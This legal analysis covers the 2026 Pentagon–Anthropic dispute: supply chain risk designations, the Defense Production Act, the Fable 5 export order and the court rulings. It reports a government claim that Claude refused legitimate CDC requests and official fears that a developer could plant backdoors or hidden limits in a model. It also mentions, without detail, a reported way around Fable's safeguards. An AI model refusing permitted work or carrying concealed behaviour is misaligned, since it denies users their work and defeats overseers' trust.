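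The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), described Anthropic's designation as the first of an American company. No earlier one is publicly known, but one could exist in secret. The Pentagon can send its notices to Congress in classified form, and when it withholds its reasons under Section 3252, it must also keep its notices to other agencies confidential. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls Section 4713 "rarely used", which fits the lack of known examples. Mayer Brown's claim covers only supply chain designations, and the government regularly debars American companies on other grounds.

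### Findings, officials and the report to Congress

Before excluding a supplier under either statute, the head of the agency must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The second finding is meant to stop an agency from using an exceptional power when an ordinary one would do. For an AI model, the alternatives might include more testing before each new version goes into use, a contractual duty to disclose changes in training, or a switch to another supplier when the contract ends.

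Neither statute lists the measures an agency must consider or specifies how much evidence it needs to reject them. The Pentagon could also argue that a measure exists but is not "reasonably available" because it would take too long. The finding therefore restrains an agency mainly when someone outside the agency can read its reasoning and object.

The agency must send congressional committees a notice that summarises the risk assessment and explains which less intrusive measures the agency considered and why they would not work. Under Section 3252, the notice goes to the defence committees and, for intelligence systems, the intelligence committees. Under Section 4713, it goes to a longer list that includes the judiciary committees and the leaders of both parties.

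The notice normally has to come before the exclusion, but neither statute imposes a waiting period, and the committees have no power to block the decision. According to Lin, the six identical letters Hegseth sent about Anthropic did not discuss less intrusive measures, and she counted this omission among the procedural errors in the Section 3252 designation.

Until December 2024, section 3252 required the secretary to have a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The acquisition chief also had to agree to the final determination. Congress removed all of these steps, and the secretary now has to consult only "procurement or other relevant officials".

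The Pentagon's regulations still required the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment when Hegseth acted. He had a recommendation from the right two officials, but the risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael told the court that a reorganisation in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing AI suppliers. That may explain why he wrote the assessment, and his office presumably knew more about AI than most. But he was assessing whether the company he was negotiating with was a threat, a conflict of interest that a separate intelligence assessment would have avoided.

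Section 4713 still requires several internal steps. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must review any assessment available from the government's central source and issue a joint recommendation finding a "significant supply chain risk". The head of the agency must then consult the chief information security officer before deciding, and must review every determination once a year. By contrast, Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. The extra steps in Section 4713 make it harder for an agency to rely on a single official, but the officials who carry them out all work for the agency that wants the exclusion.

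### When the agency can act first

In the normal procedure under Section 4713, the supplier receives notice of the joint recommendation and the information behind it, except what the agency withholds for national security or law enforcement reasons. The supplier then has 30 days to submit evidence and argument, which the head of the agency must consider before deciding. The notice stays confidential until the decision, so that customers do not hear of an accusation the supplier may be able to answer. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth announced the decision publicly on 27 February, days before the company received any formal notice.

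The statute lets the agency decide to exclude a supplier before notifying it when "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise" of the power. The agency then has 60 days from its decision to carry out the exclusion, and must tell Congress within seven days of acting. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, it must still give the supplier the missing notice, promptly consider any reply and change the decision if necessary.

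Hegseth made a finding of urgency in his determination of 3 March, the National Law Review reported. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court. On 4 June, three months after the first notice, Anthropic told the Washington court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The exclusion remained in force, and the court later joined a second petition from Anthropic to the first.

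A company's reply is worth less after the decision than before it, even if the agency reads it carefully, because by then the official has committed himself and other people have begun to act on the decision. Hegseth's post of 27 February ended "This decision is final." He could still have changed his mind, but Anthropic would have had to persuade him to reverse a decision he had announced publicly.

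It is also unclear why the Pentagon could not wait 30 days. It had given itself up to six months to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was offering to help with the move. The best answer is that the United States was at war and the exclusion had to stop new uses of Claude immediately, even if removing it from existing systems would take longer. The statute does not define urgency. The Washington court called the question "novel and difficult" in its April order refusing to suspend the exclusion, as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September, the majority held that any procedural shortfall was harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

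### When the Pentagon withholds its reasons

Section 3252 lets the secretary limit disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion, so a supplier could lose a subcontract and never learn why. The secretary must first find in writing that the risk of disclosing the information outweighs the risk of withholding it. He then notifies the affected parties only as far as necessary to carry out the exclusion.

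Subsection (c) also restricts review. When the secretary has withheld information, no action he takes "under such authority" is open to review in a bid protest at the GAO "or in any Federal court". The government could argue that this bars every kind of lawsuit, while a supplier could argue that it bars only bid protests, whether at the GAO or in court. It is also unclear whether "such authority" means the power to exclude or only the power to withhold information. A supplier could probably still bring some constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court has generally required very clear language before finding that Congress has barred them.

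None of this stopped Anthropic's case, because the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. But the restriction gives a future secretary a reason not to publish the record, since an exclusion is harder to challenge when its reasons are secret. Some secrecy is unavoidable if the evidence comes from a spy inside the supplier, but a statute could protect that evidence by letting a judge read it in private, as courts do with classified evidence under Section 4713.

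### An order to every agency

Trump's directive of 27 February was much broader than either designation, and no statute required him to make findings, consult anyone or notify Anthropic first. Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told staff that it had blocked Claude "effective immediately".

The government described these steps as "internal IT housekeeping", in which agencies chose among optional AI models. This description has some merit, since an agency does not owe a software company a hearing whenever it cancels a subscription, and a president can normally tell agencies what to prioritise. But an order that no agency may ever use a company again is closer to a debarment than to a purchasing decision, and it avoids the procedure a debarment would require.

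Under the 2018 Act, an interagency council can recommend an order excluding a supplier from more than one agency once it has given the supplier notice and 30 days to respond. The government did not use this process against Anthropic.

A company cannot easily sue over the directive, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president. It has to sue the agencies that carry it out instead. Anthropic succeeded against most of them, but Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had no power to give the order, because the company had not shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The threshold for a directive like this is therefore unsettled, and for now the limits come mainly from the Bill of Rights.

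### The hearing that the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment can require a hearing even when the statute does not. A company has to show that the government both damaged its reputation and took away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Courts then weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed or secrecy.

Before the government labels a group a foreign terrorist organisation or a "Chinese military company", it must notify the group, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. The Washington appeals court had already applied this rule to the State Department's terrorist labels, and on 18 August 2026 it applied the rule to Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's public list of Chinese military companies. The rule provides less than a debarment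 hearing, since there are no witnesses to question, but more than Section 3252 does.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could often use Section 3252 without prior notice, because the danger would be immediate or the target would be a foreign company without these rights. She found that neither reason applied to Anthropic.

A company that wins only because it should have had a hearing can remain on the list while it waits for one. In Hesai's case and the terrorism cases, the Washington court found only procedural errors and sent the decisions back to the government without cancelling them.

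### Why one dispute became two cases

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters on the same day under two statutes, and each must be challenged in a different court. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice. Anthropic petitioned after five days. The Act rules out almost every other kind of challenge, including bid protests.

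Section 3252 has no such provision. A company challenges a decision made under it in a district court, as it would most agency decisions. Anthropic, whose head office is in San Francisco, chose the federal court there. In that lawsuit it could also challenge Hegseth's post and the agencies that had followed Trump's directive, neither of which belonged in a petition about Section 4713.

An appeals court reviews the agency's decision on a written record and does not hear witnesses. In Washington, each side had 15 minutes for oral argument. A district judge can look beyond the agency's file when someone brings a constitutional claim, and Lin relied on sworn declarations from Anthropic about how its models work. The Washington ruling came about a month after Lin's, even though going straight to an appeals court should save time by removing a stage of litigation. This was partly because the appeals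 court asked for more briefs after the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration.

Within the Pentagon, the Section 4713 exclusion covers most of what the Section 3252 exclusion covered, and more. Anthropic could therefore win in California and still be unable to supply the military. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that after the September ruling the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work, but that the ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Any appeal from Lin's decision goes to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Only the Supreme Court could review both rulings.

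## Can a government force a developer to drop its safeguards?

Blacklisting a supplier does not get the government the product on its own terms. The Defense Production Act might have done that. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic on 24 February 2026, but by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation, as Endrias and Rozenshtein noted. The government never issued an order, so no court decided whether the Act reaches a developer's safety limits. The Act almost certainly lets the government get an existing model ahead of other customers. Whether the government could take the model without the contractual limits is a close question, and an order to retrain the model would probably fail.

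### What the Act allows

Title I of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2023), gives the president two powers. The priority power lets him make a company perform defence contracts before its other work and, "for the purpose of assuring such priority", make it accept them. The allocation power lets him direct where goods, services and production facilities go, "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defence requires.

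*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government uses the priority power routinely, including for software. It uses the allocation power much less often. It did so during the Korean War, to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the coronavirus pandemic, to redirect vaccines and test kits. President Biden applied the Act to AI, but only to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, and under a different title of the Act. That precedent makes it hard to argue that the Act cannot reach AI at all, but it gives little support to an order to supply a model.

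For most industrial products, the president has delegated both powers to the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon and some other agencies put priority ratings on their own orders. Hegseth could therefore have placed a priority order himself, but he would have needed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick or Trump to issue an allocation order. When he made the threat, the Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026, so any later order would depend on Congress renewing it.

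### Receiving a priority order, and refusing one

A priority order, which the regulations call a rated order, is a purchase order with a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules. The rating is either DO, which puts the order ahead of ordinary work, or DX, which puts it ahead of both ordinary work and DO orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order.

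The rating also passes down the supply chain. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with Palantir for a system that needed Claude, Palantir would have to place a rated order with Anthropic. The government could therefore reach a developer it had no contract with.

A supplier may refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided the supplier does not discriminate among customers. It may also refuse an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms because it had kept them since it began selling to the military. The Pentagon could have answered that Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for national security customers and then gave up most of those restrictions in negotiations too, so its terms were whatever it could negotiate. Anthropic's argument is stronger, because the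 two limits never changed. But winning it might not have helped, because a supplier has these rights only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", and the rule sets no test for when Commerce may do so.

Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020). The fine would be trivial for a company that Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued at $380 billion, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant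 within days.

### Objecting inside the Commerce Department

A company can also ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. It must show either that the order causes it exceptional hardship that others in its position do not suffer, or that the result is contrary to the intent of the Act. Anthropic could have argued on the second ground that Congress wrote the Act to deal with shortages, not to rewrite a seller's safety terms.

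The relevant office has 25 working days to respond, under a later edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. If it refuses, the company has 45 days to appeal to an assistant secretary, who may grant an informal hearing and must give written reasons for the decision. Meanwhile, the company has to obey the order unless Commerce excuses it in writing. Unlike Section 3252, this process leaves the decision to officials outside the department that wants the product. But those officials are judging an order that their own department issued or authorised. A developer that objects to a use of its model would also have to permit that use for five weeks or more while it waited for an answer.

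Whether the company could then go to court under the Administrative Procedure Act depends on an exemption in the Defense Production Act. The exemption frees "any regulation" issued under the Defense Production Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which govern agency rulemaking and hearings, but it does not mention sections 701 to 706, which govern judicial review. Congress narrowed the exemption in 1992; it had previously covered nearly all "functions exercised" under the Act. Since 2009, Congress has also required agencies to use ordinary public rulemaking for their priority and allocation rules.

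A developer could therefore probably challenge a particular order in court, but it would struggle to show that the military did not need the model. The Act leaves that judgment to the president, with the words "shall deem necessary or appropriate". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that similar wording gave judges no standard for reviewing a dismissal from the CIA, although it let the employee's constitutional claims go ahead. A court could more readily decide whether the Act authorises this kind of order at all, and the answer depends on what the government demands.

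### The same model, first in the queue or on new terms

An order to serve the military before other customers would have been lawful but nearly useless to the Pentagon, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude and the two limits would still have applied. The rule against discriminating entitles the military to terms as good as other customers get, but not better ones.

The Pentagon wanted Claude without the limits. Its lawyers could have argued that this is the same product on different terms of sale, since the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are the same. They could have added that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses covers those terms. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam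 dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favoured the government.

The facts that later came out in court would also have helped the government. If the two limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, removing them would not have changed the product, so it is hard to call the version without them something Anthropic does not make.

Anthropic's best reply is in the wording of the Act. The duty to accept an order exists to assure priority, and no other customer had priority over the Pentagon. Allocating something ordinarily means deciding who gets how much of it, and the Pentagon wanted to do more with the access to Claude it already had, not to get a larger share. On this reading, "upon such conditions" lets the president set conditions on how scarce goods are distributed, but not use the Act to settle a disagreement about contract terms when nothing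 is scarce. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, has found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so there is little practice to test either reading against.

Courts have also become more suspicious of old statutes put to large new uses. Under the major questions doctrine, they look for clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, and three of the justices relied on that doctrine. The government would reply that the law used for the tariffs did not mention them, whereas the Defense Production Act is explicitly about directing private industry. That reply is good when the order concerns an existing product, but much weaker when the order is to make a new one.

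### Retraining the model

If Claude itself refused to pick targets or sort through location data, the Pentagon would have needed an order to remove those refusals through retraining, and a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

The government can point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology. Baker notes that federal agencies, including the emergency management agency FEMA, have read the Act as covering goods that a company does not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it did not. FEMA's own guide for contractors is narrower than the position Baker describes, requiring a business to accept a rated order if the item "is normally sold by that business" and the business can meet the delivery terms. Anthropic could also cite a magistrate judge in New York who refused to make Apple help unlock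 an iPhone. But a magistrate judge in California had ordered Apple to help in another case, and in both cases the government relied on a statute that gave it much less power than the Act does.

Forcing a developer to remove safeguards would also be difficult in practice. The Act does not apply to contracts of employment, so the government can give orders to Anthropic but not to its engineers, who could resign. Those who stayed would be removing safeguards they believed in from a system whose behaviour is hard to predict even when everyone involved is trying to get it right. The Pentagon would then have to test whether the work had been done well, and it would be relying on a supplier it had just coerced, which is a strange risk for a government worried about sabotage.

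### Is compelled retraining compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. A developer could argue that training a model involves editorial choices about which answers to give and which requests to decline, and that an order to reverse those choices would force the developer to express values it rejects. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites carrying a message she opposed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognised that a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts can be protected expression.

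*Moody* also shows how unsettled this is. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the choosing to an AI system. Anthropic could fairly answer that people wrote the principles on which it trains Claude, and that it publishes them. A written principle is only loosely connected to a particular refusal, but that connection is closer than the one between a company and an algorithm that just learns what users click on.

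The government would say it wanted a working tool and was not trying to make Anthropic say anything. It could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require universities that took federal money to allow military recruiters on campus. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what the universities did, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the universities' own. Similarly, nobody would mistake an output on a classified network for Anthropic's opinion.

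The compelled speech argument is probably stronger for surveillance than for weapons, because a refusal trained into a model on moral grounds looks more like expression than one trained in because the developer thinks the product is not yet reliable enough. Even if a court found compelled speech in both cases, the government could try to justify it by military necessity. That would be difficult, because the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and others within a few months, and the government would have to explain why it needed to change this company's model when it could use another.

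### If the Act is not enough

A president might claim that as commander in chief he does not need the Act. The leading case against that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). With a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that he had no power to do it.

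Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. An order to supply Claude first would be in the strongest position. An order to retrain it would be in the weakest position if a court read the Act as deliberately limited to products a company already sells, and in the uncertain middle if the court thought Congress had never considered the matter.

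When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act contained a procedure for requisitioning property. His lawyers admitted that he had not followed it and called it too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress repealed the procedure in 2009, so a president could not use it to take over an AI model today.

Government lawyers could argue that the steel case is different because steel mills are far from the battlefield, while Claude was in use in military operations. A commander does have more freedom over the tools his forces are already using. But the Court ruled against the government even though the steel was going into weapons for a war in progress. An order to a company's engineers in San Francisco is also an order to civilians at home.

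### Threats that never become orders

As Rozenshtein pointed out, Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible enough to change what Anthropic did, whether or not he was right about any of this. It failed with Anthropic, but Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting the company would show other companies what the government was willing to do to get its way.

The main precedent on this kind of pressure is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, was investigating insurance schemes linked to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on its other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to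 persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power to coerce others into punishing or suppressing its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's authority, the wording of the message, whether it mentioned consequences and how the listener understood it.

Hegseth's ultimatum was clearly coercive by those measures, but *Vullo* forbids only coercion aimed at speech. He could say that he wanted a contract changed, whatever Amodei thought, and a buyer is allowed to bargain hard. His later announcement that military contractors must stop doing business with Anthropic is much more like the conduct in *Vullo*, because he used companies that depend on the government to isolate a company that had criticised the government.

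Threats are also hard to challenge in court. There is usually no final decision to review, and in February nobody outside the government could be sure which of the three demands an order would contain. A company that gives in has signed a contract and seldom wants to sue its new customer. If a company refuses, the official may drop the threat, as Hegseth apparently did within three days, leaving nothing for a judge to block.

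Outsiders have an even harder time challenging government pressure on a company. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said federal officials had pressed social media companies into removing their posts lacked standing to sue. They could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, caused the removals. Anyone who suspected that a developer had weakened a safeguard to avoid what happened to Anthropic would face the same problem, since the developer might have had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

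Winning the argument does not guarantee a remedy either. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Federal officials are better protected from such claims than she was. The NRA sued her under a statute that covers state officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for retaliating against speech. A developer can still ask for an injunction, but only if the threat lasts long enough.

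### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the government did issue an order about a model's safeguards, but it thought the safeguards were too weak. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

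*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. No independent body decided who was right. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

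The government used export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. The government's case is weakest on whether someone who types a question into a model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they have, because the user sees an answer and never the weights or the code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government would probably reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on enough of Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this.

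An export order is harder to challenge than an order under the Defense Production Act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, leaving a company to argue that the order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Where the rules allow an appeal within the department, it goes to the under secretary who runs the export bureau (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Appeals and Judicial Review*). The under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the Fable order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

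A customer sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, 18 days after imposing it, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that access would start returning on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described. The government thus got commitments in under three weeks, using a legal theory that might have failed in court. It was also asking for more safety work, which Anthropic had much less reason to resist than a demand to remove its limits.

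## Why did the California court rule for Anthropic?

The Commerce Department lifted its export order before any judge had ruled on it, but the Pentagon never withdrew the Section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the designation twice, provisionally in March 2026 and finally on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a hearing, and used a statute about sabotage without any real reason to expect sabotage. She did not decide whether the Pentagon should be free to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

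### The interim order of March

On 26 March, Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps matters as they were until the judge can decide the whole case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies Anthropic had sued from carrying out Trump's directive, and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation or Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. An injunction bond protects a defendant against losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, and Lin set it at $100.

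The government could still do anything it could lawfully have done on 27 February, before Trump's post. The Pentagon kept moving away from Claude, and at a hearing on 30 July, James Harlow of the Justice Department told Lin that it expected to finish the move by 30 September, according to Parloff's (2026) live notes on *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

Michael called the injunction a "disgrace" and said it would disrupt the military's ability to operate with the partners it chose, AP (2026) reported. The order let the Pentagon choose its own suppliers, but he had a point about subcontractors, because the injunction blocked a quick way to keep Claude out of other companies' products. The Pentagon lost little in practice, since the parallel exclusion under Section 4713 stayed in force and Lin had no power to review it.

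### The Michael memorandum and access to deployed models

In August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter. The government had filed its full record by then, and Lin called it "slim" because Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March contained all of the government's reasoning.

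Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. He said the risk had become unacceptable because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, and questioned one use of Claude. He added that it had used the negotiations for publicity and behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

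Anthropic answered the technical claims with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy said that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, switch it off, or see the military's prompts. He added that a deployed model is static, so it cannot drift. The tests of each new model, which Anthropic does not run or supervise, use prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of other models and of people.

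The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its account changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. They now argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model.

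Harlow made the best case for this fear at the July hearing. The army can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specifications, but it cannot do this with a frontier model. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the government's description of such models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. Harlow added that the Pentagon always needs the latest model, so each delivery gives the developer another chance to add an undisclosed limit. As an example of what could go wrong, he said the commercial version of Claude had refused legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

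Lin accepted that models are opaque, but every developer's models are, and she thought many defence suppliers could hide something in an update. The government did not show that the Pentagon's tests would miss a hidden change, or claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found tampering. She therefore treated Anthropic's evidence about the tests as undisputed. A better-prepared government case might have gone differently on this point, because nobody in the litigation measured how reliably such tests catch behaviour a developer deliberately concealed.

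The designation also poorly matched the danger the government described. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, government lawyers agreed at the March hearing that a contractor could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. If Anthropic might poison its models, code written by Claude would be an obvious way for the harm to reach the military.

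### Was it retaliation for speech?

To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

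The government argued that the case involved only a supplier refusing a customer's terms, not speech. That reasonably describes the refusal itself. A company that turns down a contract does not gain constitutional protection for that decision by giving an interview about it.

Lin replied that people can speak about matters of great public importance while they bargain. She cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public union's pay negotiations with a state as speech about such matters. Anthropic was arguing about how far the government should be allowed to use frontier AI, which affects many more people than the parties to one contract. Lin also held, though she didn't need to, that Anthropic was protected when it explained its limits to the Pentagon in private.

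The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others from speaking. Trade associations told the court that their members, who sell to the government, feared the same treatment. In another brief, 38 people working at major AI companies said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

Michael's memorandum is the best evidence of motive, because he listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons the risk had increased. Hegseth's post complained of the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin also thought it made little sense to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, unless the aim was to make a public example of Anthropic.

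Some of Lin's other inferences are weaker. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she read this as a complaint about public pressure because the private talks had been polite. But Trump immediately went on to accuse the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract.

The government's best argument was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports this, since he threatened to designate the company if it did not accept "all lawful uses" but did not ask it to stop talking to reporters. Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticised the government's position and refused its terms, so the timing of the punishment, a day later, does not show which provoked it.

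Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years without causing any security concern. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March. She concluded that the Pentagon was willing to sign with Anthropic once it had punished the company for going public.

The judge also relied on the government's claim that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. That is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, in which Hegseth was prepared to forgo the designation if Anthropic signed. But the ultimatum also creates a problem for the government, because signing would not have prevented sabotage.

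The evidence that speech was one of the government's motives is therefore strong. It is less clear that the government would have left Anthropic alone if the company had refused quietly. But the government had to prove that it would have acted against Anthropic anyway, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

### The more lenient test for contractors

The government has more freedom to restrict the speech of people who work for it than other people's speech. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services well. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended this test to independent contractors. The government wanted Lin to use it because, it said, it had acted throughout as a dissatisfied customer.

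Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had done far more than end a contract. It had permanently excluded Anthropic from every federal agency, told private companies to stop dealing with it and tried to deter others from doing the same. Harlow conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* would probably not cover measures unconnected with any government contract. He said that Hegseth's ban on commerce was no longer part of the case and that Lin should judge each remaining measure separately. Lin instead considered them together and treated his answers as a concession that she should.

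She applied the lenient test anyway and reached the same result. Protecting military systems is a legitimate interest, but the government had cut Anthropic off from agencies with no role in national security and from private business unrelated to the military. It gave no evidence that either step was necessary to prevent a hypothetical act of sabotage.

Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared Anthropic. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. When Lin asked in July whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude, Harlow objected that the question called for confidential information and concerned events after the designation.

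He had a fair point, because NASA's use of a model in April is weak evidence of what Hegseth believed on 3 March. Michael's email of 4 March is much better evidence. On 2 March Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile company that posed an "unacceptable national security threat". In the email, two days later, he told its chief executive that they were close to a deal.

The government's most useful precedent on appeal may be *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, rejected a similar retaliation claim. Talking points issued with an executive order contained hostile remarks, but the order had a legitimate security purpose, and the court found that the president would have issued it anyway. Lin distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the challenged measures themselves.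 The government can reply that this is true mainly of the two social media posts, and that Michael's memorandum also contains reasons unrelated to the press.

Harlow was less convincing about the limits of his argument. Lin asked him about a government that ended the contracts of everyone who had ever criticised the president, saying it could no longer trust them. According to Parloff, Harlow said that *Pickering* would still apply and that the outcome would depend on the facts the government could present. Lin later cited his reluctance to answer a similar question plainly as evidence of how far the government's theory could go.

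### Why Anthropic should have had a hearing

To establish a constitutional right to a hearing, Anthropic had to show both a damaged reputation and the loss of a legal right, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court found such a loss when officials posted the names of excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol.

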